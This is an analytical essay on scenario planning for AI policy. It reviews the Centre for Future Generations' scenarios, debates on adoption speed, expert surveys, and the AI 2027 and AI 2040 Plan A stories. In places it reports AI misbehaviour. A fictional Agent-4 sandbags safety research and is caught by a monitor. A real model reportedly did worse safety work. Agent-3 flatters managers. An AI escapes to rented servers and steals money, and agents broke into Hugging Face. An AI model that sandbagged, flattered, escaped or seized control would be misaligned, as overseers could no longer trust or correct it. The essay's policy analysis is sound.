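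The distinction is clear for a car and for a parliament, but *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about the cases in between. A benefits office might let AI draft its letters, then assess claims, then hear appeals, and then propose rule changes that ministers nearly always approve. Each step is a task, yet by the end AI largely decides who receives public money. Amodei's rivals face the same difficulty because they are automating the same kinds of work. He accused some of them of repeating slogans about human control without building different products.

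Anthropic has to decide how much human involvement to keep in its own work. It said in its filing to sell shares that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Amodei wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say how much human involvement would be enough.

One way to distinguish delegation from disempowerment is to ask whether people could go back to making a decision themselves, and whether they would accept the difficulty of doing so. Someone in a self-driving car can usually stop it and find another way home, but a benefits office that dismissed its caseworkers ten years ago may have nobody left who knows how to assess a claim.

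## Scenario sets for policymakers and the speed at which people adapt

A government that wants enough trained caseworkers to run its benefits office without AI has to pay them for years before it learns whether it needed them. It can't wait for a reliable forecast of AI, because nobody has one. Planners in this position often write a set of contrasting futures and look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. The usual steps are:

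1. List the forces that could shape the future, such as the reliability of AI, its price, the age of the population and public trust.
2. Choose the few that matter most to the decision and are hardest to predict. The age of the population matters to a benefits office, but demographers can forecast it fairly well, so it can be the same in every future.
3. Combine different outcomes of the chosen forces. Two forces with two outcomes each give four futures.
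4. Write a narrative for each future that explains how the world gets there from the present.
5. Test each policy in every future.

Keeping all the caseworkers would waste money if AI proved reliable, but could let the office keep working if AI failed after everyone depended on it. Paying a small reserve of former caseworkers to stay in practice might do reasonably well in both cases.

### Whether the method improves decisions

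Herman Kahn developed the scenario method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell wrote scenarios in which the price of oil rose sharply. It did so in late 1973, and Shell is said to have reacted faster than its rivals. This is the method's most famous success, but the story comes largely from people who worked on the scenarios, and one company's good year isn't enough evidence to tell what caused it.

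Experiments on scenario planning have given mixed results. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that students who used it were less swayed by the way a choice was worded. But when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine a country's possible futures in detail, the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to far more than 100%.

Detail can also make a single story too convincing. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a break cannot be more likely than a break alone. Scenario sets may therefore stop people from believing in only one future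 but lead them to overestimate the likelihood of several.

### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used an elaborate version of the method to help policymakers plan for AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how far a few developers control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two alternative endings.

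| Scenario | Main development | Yearly growth in training compute | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | AI reaches a ceiling and spreads slowly | 2.5-fold | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Three US firms dominate | 3-fold | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | An escaped AI prompts cooperation | 3.25-fold | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | The US and China run secret projects | 3.25-fold | Hot War; Multipolar World |
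| Take-off | AI automates AI research | 3.5-fold | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The growth figures refer to the computing used to train the largest model, before shortages of power, chips and data slow the increase.

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team began with 25 parameters, features of the world that could change an important decision. It kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another and treated each as either happening or not. One is whether AI at least triples the speed of the whole AI research process. This gave 512 combinations, and the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the US and China would not start an arms race unless AI was speeding up AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations. It grouped the rest into about ten futures and revised them with the help of 20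 experts.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* chose its scenarios for their relevance to policy, so the set can't show which futures are likely. It omits a future in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. The stated reason is that misuse matters more to policymakers, not that the combination is improbable. The paper also declines to assign likelihoods. Yet one of its main conclusions is that futures without disruption are unlikely. That may well be true, but leaving such futures out of the set isn't evidence for it.

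### Where people enter the scenarios

None of the nine core parameters describes how ordinary people respond to AI. The team considered including a public backlash, in which over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely, but left it out because it would mainly affect scenarios through other parameters. It also left out rapid uptake, defined as a billion weekly users, because it thought uptake depended on how capable and safe the systems were and how strongly developers competed.

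That treatment of uptake contains an assumption about human nature: that people will use AI once it is good enough. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much people entrust to AI, which matters most here. More than a billion people now use AI, but a person who asks it for recipes and one who lets it manage a pension count equally towards the total.

People's behaviour appears in the narratives instead. In Diplomacy, millions of consumers refuse to use AI and support businesses that promise human service. In Take-off, senior engineers start deferring to their company's AI. By 2030 the heads of organisations mostly approve its recommendations, because those who overruled it have learned that it is nearly always right. These reactions are plausible, but readers can't tell what would have happened if people had reacted differently.

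Only two of the five pairs of endings differ mainly because of what people decide. In Big AI, the ending depends on whether executives threaten to withdraw their services from governments that regulate them. In Arms Race, it depends on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it, and the blockade ends in American concessions. The other pairs depend mainly on whether a technique works or what goals the machines have. The Centre for Future Generations itself warns that resistance to AI is "consistently underexamined".

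### The Plateau with more trusting people

By late 2026, the best public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person a day, so The Plateau's account of AI agents already looks wrong. The scenario is still useful for testing an assumption about people, because its technology changes the least.

In the published version, developers run short of good training data and AI agents lose track of long tasks. Companies take years to adopt AI because they need customised systems, security reviews and staff training. Investors lose interest. In A Bright Winter, doctors learn to check AI's diagnoses and most people have time to adapt.

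Suppose the technology stays the same but people hand over work as soon as an agent seems competent. An accounting firm gives an agent 1,000 jobs a month, each with 20 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It finishes about 82% of jobs without a mistake (0.99²⁰), so about 180 jobs a month contain at least one. About 18 of those reach clients if accountants check the work and catch nine faulty jobs in ten, but all 180 do if they trust the agent without checking its work.

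More trust would also change how the industry develops. Companies that trust AI enough to skip the reviews and the training can adopt it in months. Their purchases raise sales, so investors have less reason to leave and developers can spend more on getting around the shortage of data. The speed of AI progress, one of the two axes, may therefore depend partly on how trusting people are. Clients might turn against AI after some expensive failures, but by then the accountants could be as out of practice as the lawyers who no longer checked contracts.

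Trusting people would also suffer more in Decentralised Mayhem, where hackers get hold of powerful open models, because a company that gives an agent access to its bank account has more to lose. Very suspicious people would be safer from faulty accounts and hacked agents, but patients would miss out on correct AI diagnoses.

These differences affect which policies look sensible. A law requiring a doctor to sign off on every AI diagnosis adds little in A Bright Winter, where doctors already check. If doctors trusted the AI more, the law could save lives, unless they signed without looking. If patients were suspicious, it might speed up adoption by reassuring them. All three versions start at the same point on the centre's axes, so a policymaker who tested the law only against the published scenario could easily misjudge it.

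### Katzke's review of scenario planning for AI risk

Corin Katzke, who reviewed scenario methods for the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends them because forecasts of AI have been unreliable. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there has been no earlier transition to advanced AI. In one tournament, specialists and forecasters with strong records spent months debating the risk of extinction from AI without converging.

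Katzke builds scenarios from *strategic parameters*, features of the world that largely determine which policies are appropriate. Examples are how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment is. One actor may be able to choose a parameter that another has to take as given. A health ministry, for instance, has little control over how much patients trust a chatbot, but the company that designs the chatbot's manner has a good deal of control over it.

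Considering parameters together matters because the best value of one can depend on another. Most people worried about AI would prefer it to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and would prefer alignment to be easy. But if alignment is easy, an early arrival could be better, because people would get the benefits sooner.

Combinations multiply quickly, which makes this method difficult. One study of European competition law used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which gives 486 combinations (3⁴ × 6), so it examined the parameters one by one. Another study, with 14 parameters and over 15 million combinations, surveyed experts and used a computer to find four clusters in their answers. This makes the task manageable, but Katzke points out that the clusters are only as trustworthy as the experts' forecasts, whose reliability was the original problem.

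Katzke judges a strategy within a scenario using threat models and theories of victory. A *threat model* describes a route to an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), while a *theory of victory* describes a route to avoiding one, such as strong international regulation. He thinks theories of victory may be more useful because planning for one outcome is easier than avoiding many, but researchers have developed far fewer of them.

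He also wants a theory of victory to keep reducing the risk. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the yearly risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every year, the total would stay below 10% forever. That decline depends on people continuing to inspect laboratories and improve safeguards long after the public has lost interest.

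Katzke accepts that scenario planning doesn't remove the need for forecasts. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, somebody has to judge which are more likely. Planners can then concentrate on forecasting the parameters that would change their decision.

### How fast people change the way they work

Forecasters of AI's effects probably disagree more about how quickly people adapt than about anything else they assume about people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform society over decades. They also consider electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

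*Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their argument, divides the process into four steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations change their procedures, laws and habits to suit the products. The last step took decades for electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building, which many did only when they built a new factory.

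Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is far more optimistic than the sceptical chapter on Kurzweil with the same title. He thinks powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. But he also lists human constraints, including rules on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and gives the example of an air force with no spare planes, which gains little from more pilots.

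Computer scientists use a simple formula for this kind of limit, called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of a process *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and six years of trials and approval. Making the laboratory work ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4, so the process is about 1.6 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only another four months or so. If regulators also accepted trials half as long, the total would fall to about three years.

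Amodei and his critics agree that people can slow AI's effects, but disagree about how long the delay will last. Amodei expects AI to get around many constraints over time, for example by designing clinical trials that need fewer patients. The economist Tyler Cowen replies in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human imperfections and institutions will hold progress back more than Amodei thinks.

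The comparison with electricity may also fail. An electric motor could not rearrange a factory, but an AI agent might learn to use the software, forms and instructions that a company already has. Özcan and colleagues assume this in *Take-off*, where agents fit into existing workplaces and adoption is faster than in any earlier technological revolution. A tool that does 80% of a job forces a company to reorganise the other 20%, but one that does the whole job might replace the employee without any reorganisation. The blogger oliviahelens similarly objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow early effects do not prove that AI resembles past technologies. Even with a perfect digital employee, however, people would still have to settle questions of trust and legal liability.

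The evidence so far shows that people have adopted AI quickly but results have come more slowly. Narayanan, in slides for the World Bank, cites 2024 figures showing that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Those two figures would fit Amdahl's law if writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, unless AI also took over testing, review and decisions about what to build.

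Organisations can change faster when their managers demand it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them. But the study counted proposed changes rather than finished products, and programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, so it is not a good guide to how fast hospitals or courts would adapt.

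These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that using AI is different from benefiting from it. But they don't confirm that transformation will take decades, and Amodei also expected bottlenecks at first. If the gap between coding and releases closed within a few years as AI took on the remaining tasks, that would support Amodei's view. If the gap persisted while the models kept improving, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right.

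Governments may adapt more slowly than the scenarios suggest. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. Real OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. More than four months later, none of the three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The fictional incident might alarm the public more because the agent escaped from a product with millions of users, but the real case still gives reason to doubt that one incident will be enough to make governments act quickly.

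Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that social effects arise from people and technology together, so forecasters can't work them out from the technology alone. Harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened when the guide was written in 2025.

### What experts expect to happen to people by 2035

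Adapting may also change people themselves. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would affect 12 human traits over the next decade. It invited more than 2,000 people, including technology developers, academics and policy specialists, and 301 answered at least one question between December 2024 and February 2025.

For nine traits, more respondents expected mostly negative change than mostly positive change. These were deep thinking, social and emotional intelligence, confidence in one's own abilities, trust in shared values, mental well-being, empathy and moral judgement, agency, a sense of identity and purpose, and the ability to think about one's own thinking. The other three were curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The results for six of the 12 show the range:

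| Trait | Mostly negative | Mostly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Deep thinking about complex ideas | 50% | 21% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% | 29% |
| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36% | 27% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% |

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's figures, no more than 50% of the experts predicted mainly negative change in any of the nine areas, although the center writes on one of its pages that "most" did. Half expected the overall effect on being human to be good and bad in fairly equal measure, while 23% expected mostly bad changes and 16% mostly good ones. They agreed more about the size of the change, which 61% thought would be at least deep and meaningful.

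The centre calls the exercise a "nonscientific canvassing" because it did not choose respondents at random. At most about 15% of those invited took part, and people with strong worries may have been more willing to answer. Even in a random sample of 255, roughly the number who answered each question, a gap of nine or ten points could easily arise by chance. The gaps for decision-making, creativity and thinking about one's own thinking are no larger than this, so the count of nine against three is less reliable than it sounds. Many respondents were experts on technology, not psychology.

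Another problem with the wording is that respondents could judge a trait with or without AI's help. Someone who always uses AI may make better decisions with it than they did before, but worse ones when the system is down. This ambiguity could explain why the same group was pessimistic about deep thinking and optimistic about problem-solving. The difference is crucial for the benefits office because the government pays its caseworkers for what they can do alone.

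The American public was more pessimistic than the experts. In Elon University's *Poll*, published in September 2025, more adults expected harm than benefit for all 12 traits. For the ability to act independently, 49% expected harm and 11% expected benefit, compared with 44% and 29% of the experts. The public's pessimism is relevant to how readily people will adopt AI, though neither group's answers measure what AI will do to people. Pessimism has not stopped people from adopting AI so far, and those who expect to lose confidence in their own abilities might delegate more as a result.

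## AI 2027 and AI 2040, a forecast and a plan by the same team

The Centre for Future Generations wrote five futures and declined to say which was most likely, whereas *AI 2027* presents one detailed story as a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published it in April 2025. In July 2026 they published a second story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what governments ought to do. Both stories start from similar technology, so most of the difference between disaster in *AI 2027* and success in *AI 2040* comes from how people behave.

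### A forecast in the form of a story

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They described events up to mid-2025, asked what would most likely happen next, and continued to an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. Their first finished version ended with AI taking over, so they added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 *tabletop exercises* (role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies or AIs) and comments from more than 100 people.

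AI 2027's chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends. METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. At the faster rate, the length grows 64-fold in two years. By March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that programs better than any human. From then on trends are a poorer guide, because AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The authors thought events could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

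The team chose 2027 because it was the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less would pick 2027 as the best guess, while still giving an 85% chance that it will be some other year.

### The decision of October 2027

In the story, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September a newer model, Agent-4, is improving the company's algorithms 50 times as fast as people could alone. An older model that monitors it notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later did worse work on safety research too, but OpenAI found no evidence of a plan behind it.)

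In AI 2027, a whistleblower goes to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a Chinese company is two months behind. Algorithms are improving at 50 times the normal pace, so a two-month pause would give up more than eight years of ordinary progress. The scenario then splits into one branch where the company races on and AI takes over, and another where it slows down and people keep control, although the authors disagree with many of the choices people make even there.

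This dilemma arises only because of what AI 2027 assumes about people. American officials believe that losing to China would be catastrophic, and they would rather widen their lead than negotiate. China is behind and has reason to want an arms-control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. AI 2027 is applying Vinge's premise about competition to these two governments.

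Secrecy makes the problem worse. Few people know what the best models can do beyond OpenBrain's inner circle, a few dozen officials and many Chinese spies. The company had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government learns nothing. When the US government demands security clearances, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because they might leak information.

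The officials who do know about the models mostly hear good news. The President follows advisers from the technology industry who oppose nationalising OpenBrain, and the company assures him that its systems are fully obedient. Inside OpenBrain, anyone who doubts this has to prove their case. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is one real precedent. The night before, engineers at the contractor that made its boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection.

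The assumption about rivalry is harder to check. Companies in the story ask for regulation only when they are falling behind. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. But a company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown until someone has to carry it out, so the endorsements don't show what either company would do with a rival two months behind.

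### Whether role-players act like leaders

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes the tabletop exercise, which the team has run more than 30 times. Each game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. Most games end with superintelligence. All of them involve cyberattacks, some involve an invasion of Taiwan, and a few involve a third world war.

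Role-play can predict human decisions surprisingly well. In 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green disguised six real conflicts and asked people how they would end. People relying on their own judgement were right 28% of the time, about the same as guessing. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and groups who acted out the conflicts were right 64% of the time. Many of the players were students, so they didn't need to resemble the people they represented. Acting out a dispute probably helps because each player has to respond to real opposition instead of imagining both sides. But Green gave his players a short list of possible outcomes, and the conflicts were familiar kinds, such as a dispute over nurses' pay.

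Military games are closer to the subject. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified American wargames found that officials and officers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play, which fits how real leaders have behaved since 1945. Other games were worse guides to what leaders would do. In a 1964 Pentagon game that included senior American officials, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, but the United States began a long bombing campaign the next year. Organisers can also influence the result. In a large 2002 exercise, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet, and the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do.

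The organisers of the AI Futures Project's exercise choose its starting point, April 2027, when an American company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Players can decide how to conduct the race, but their choices can't show whether there would be one. Unlike a president, a player who nationalises a company also risks nothing. Even if the players behaved exactly like leaders, 25 games would be too few to reveal everything that could happen. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance in each game would have about a 7% chance of never appearing (0.9²⁵). The exercises are therefore better for finding moves the authors had overlooked than for estimating how likely those moves are.

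### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. The team averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%. The team judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on pace. The examples below separate technical and commercial predictions from those about how people and companies would behave.

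| Kind | Prediction | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 85% on a coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Technical | AI would speed up AI software research | Behind pace |
| Commercial | Leading company earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Commercial | Leading company worth $500 billion by June | Reached by October |
| Human | AI agents struggle to get widespread use | Correct |
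| Human | Many companies still find uses for them | Broadly correct |
| Human | Rivals 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months behind, among top US companies |

The mistake about rivals matters most for the story. If OpenBrain's American competitors were only weeks behind, it could lose its lead to them, as well as to China, during a two-month pause. A closer race also gives some support to a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, objecting that the scenario assumes one or two dominant AIs when many could compete.

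The grading provides almost no evidence about how leaders behave. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reassures the government in the same passage that describes its model's talent for hacking and bioweapons, and the team graded the talents but not the reassurance. The important political decisions come in 2027, so nobody can grade them yet. A good record on revenue and coding is a reason to trust the team about technology, but it is little evidence of whether a president would ignore a treaty offer.

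Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines again. In February 2026, his median date for the full automation of coding was 2029. By July, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he expected the full automation of AI research, a harder milestone, by the end of 2028.

### The plan

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July. The AI Futures Project's announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

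Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for both scenarios, explains how this comes about in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In *AI 2040*, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals behave believably and cheat when it benefits them. China accepts the deal partly because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie. It had the same motive in *AI 2027*, but American diplomats turned it away, so the two scenarios differ in how America responds.

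Under the deal, AI developers publish how they train their models, and more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Inspectors track chips from the factory to data centres that both governments can monitor. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The main events are:

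| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2029 | The two governments pursue a deal |
| 2033 | Every citizen starts to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| Mid-2030s | AI development pauses at the level of the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | 8% of Americans are in paid work |
| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

During the pause, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Once people are confident that AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make everyday policy. Alexander's reason is that people cause most of the remaining dangers, such as broken treaties and coups. The plan thus requires governments to restrain themselves for about a decade before this handover.

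### AI advisers and the missing political will

Governments often fail to do what they know would help. Alexander says the political will for the plan's reforms comes from AI advisers. Voters, politicians and journalists consult trustworthy AI forecasters, which give them convincing predictions about which policies will go well and which would lead to mass poverty or worse.

This can't explain the deal with China, because the best advisers arrive after it. People therefore have to make the hardest decision with roughly today's tools, and the scenario simply assumes that Americans make it well.

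Trust is still a problem in the 2030s, when Plan A keeps expert-level AIs in guarded data centres because it doesn't assume they are fully aligned. Guards can stop an AI from escaping but not from giving slanted advice. *AI 2027* describes this danger. OpenBrain's managers come to trust Agent-3 because it does well on short-term decisions, which they can check, but it tends to flatter them, which makes it less useful on questions where they can't check its answers. The plan offers some protection, since AIs from rival companies and countries check one another and open research makes hidden biases easier to find. That should help with factual questions, but it would do less for a senator who accepts the forecast and expects to lose an election by acting on it.

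### A dividend for people without work

By 2036–37, 92% of Americans have no paid work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo expects their material needs to be more than met, with robots building them new homes. But he also expects massive social disruption, with new ideologies and political factions. The evidence on whether people can be content without work is mixed, and none of it covers a whole society.

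The plan works only if people accept this life, or at least don't rebel against it. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* argues that the dividend helps sustain the deal, because the public would turn against a transition that enriched only a few firms. The dividend's size therefore matters politically. To rise from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold, doubling every four months. Under the plan, nations limit economic growth to one doubling a year, so the economy could grow at most fourfold in those two years. The dividend's share of the economy would have to rise at least 16-fold, for example from 5% to 80%.

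The comparison is rough, because the scenario ties the dividend to the supply of computing power and adjusts dollars for steep falls in prices. But if it is even roughly right, the owners of AI would give up most of the economy's income within two years. The team warns that governments have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". And 92% of Americans would depend on the payment but could no longer threaten to strike over it.

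Alaska has paid its residents a very popular yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, voters overwhelmingly rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend to about half, and politicians have fought over its size ever since. Voters can defend such a payment, but its popularity doesn't guarantee that it will continue in full, even where most people still have jobs.

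Some economists would also doubt that there would be so much to share. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic, treats GDP 32% higher by 2030 as its extreme case, or about 7% growth a year over four years. Plan A has growth of around 85% in 2032–33. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different years and different AI. But Plan A needs factories, mines and power stations to multiply almost as fast as software, which is the kind of growth Caplan found implausible in Hanson's scenario.

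### What 100 to 1 means for public debate

Kokotajlo expects AIs to think about 100 times as fast as people, and he argues that human thinking will slow social change. Someone who follows politics for half an hour a day spends about 183 hours on it in a year. In that year, a single AI running without a break at that speed does the equivalent of 876,000 hours of human thinking, about 4,800 times as much, and the scenario has far more AIs than people.

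Kokotajlo thinks the real pace of change would fall somewhere between the human and AI speeds, because people would have AI assistants. Amdahl's law gives a way to estimate where. Suppose passing a law normally takes a year, with 80% of the time spent on research and drafting and 20% on people reading, arguing and changing their minds. If AI does the research and drafting 100 times as fast, the whole process takes about two and a half months. Making the AIs infinitely fast would save only another three days. In those two and a half months, however, each AI would have had the equivalent of about 21 years to find loopholes in the law or think of a better one.

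Human slowness is a useful brake only if humans remain part of the process. Overwhelmed voters could ask their AI assistants to choose which arguments were worth hearing, and then to recommend how to vote. Debate would speed up, but people would play a smaller and smaller part in the result. Elections wouldn't solve the problem either. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow 16-fold in one presidential term, so voters would be judging a president on promises made for a very different country.

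### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a method for finding hidden optimism in a policy. The proposer writes a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. For example, a story about retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI soon stops being plausible if the AI can also do the jobs they are retraining for.

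A second question is whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their own interests, given what others are doing. If a country signs a treaty it could profitably break, the author has to explain why it doesn't. The team found a gap in AI 2040 this way. They had the United States and China agree to a pause before anyone had the technology to verify it, so they added a crash programme to develop that technology.

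The team acknowledges that passing the test does not make a story likely. Writing a story out in detail can also make its author overconfident. One reader objected that the equilibrium question assumes rational leaders, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example of policy driven by ego or whim. This objection weakens the test as a way to predict what leaders will do, but a plan that fails even when everyone is rational has a more serious problem.

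Plan A does well when the test concerns China. The authors assume that it cheats as much as it can, and they design the inspections accordingly. Other actors get much less scrutiny:

- *AI companies.* Publishing their training methods would give away much of what makes them valuable. They have the money to fight this in Congress and the courts, and a general endorsement of slowing down is no promise to surrender trade secrets. The plan gets past them mainly because America is wise by stipulation.
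- *Later presidents.* A deal made in 2029 has to survive any new administration that takes office in 2033 or 2037. If each had an 80% chance of keeping it, the deal would last until 2040 with a probability of 64%, before counting any change of mind in Beijing. Alexander himself points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.
- *A government that wants more power.* A long comment on the plan's announcement asks why Washington wouldn't just take over the AI companies, since it has the legal means and voters dislike them. The commenter also doubts that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the authors do.

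If the deal collapsed, the computing power built up under it, which Tom Davidson of Forethought calls "dry tinder", could make a new race much faster. Kokotajlo estimates that 100 times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year could take about five weeks. He therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that a strike would not necessarily start a war.

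That safeguard looks weaker by 2036, when machines do nearly all the work. Destroying the new data centres would then presumably wreck the economy that pays the dividend, and each government would have to believe that the other would really do it. Nuclear deterrence has worked with threats of this kind, but it also requires leaders to stay calm in every crisis. AI 2040 stipulates that American leaders will stay calm, but it can't stipulate the same for Chinese leaders.

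In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now thinks serious American regulation should come first, partly because voters want it anyway, and that it would make an agreement with China more likely.

He also cites the Second World War as evidence that rivals this hostile can cooperate (reported in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). American and Soviet officials planned together constantly, although their countries had recently been on opposing sides and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The example shows that cooperation doesn't require trust. But the two countries had a common enemy that had already attacked the Soviet Union, whereas many politicians still doubt that AI is an enemy. The alliance also fell apart within a few years of victory, and Plan A has to last for more than a decade.

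### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Readers have disputed that comparison. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if the fear of an AI takeover is mistaken, a slowdown would delay useful inventions for nothing. Another replied that competition could still concentrate power or gradually disempower people without a takeover. On the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a reader doubted that material so far "out there" would persuade policymakers. If that reader is right, the treaty would face an obstacle before its technical details mattered, because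 a president has to take superintelligence seriously before proposing to delay it.
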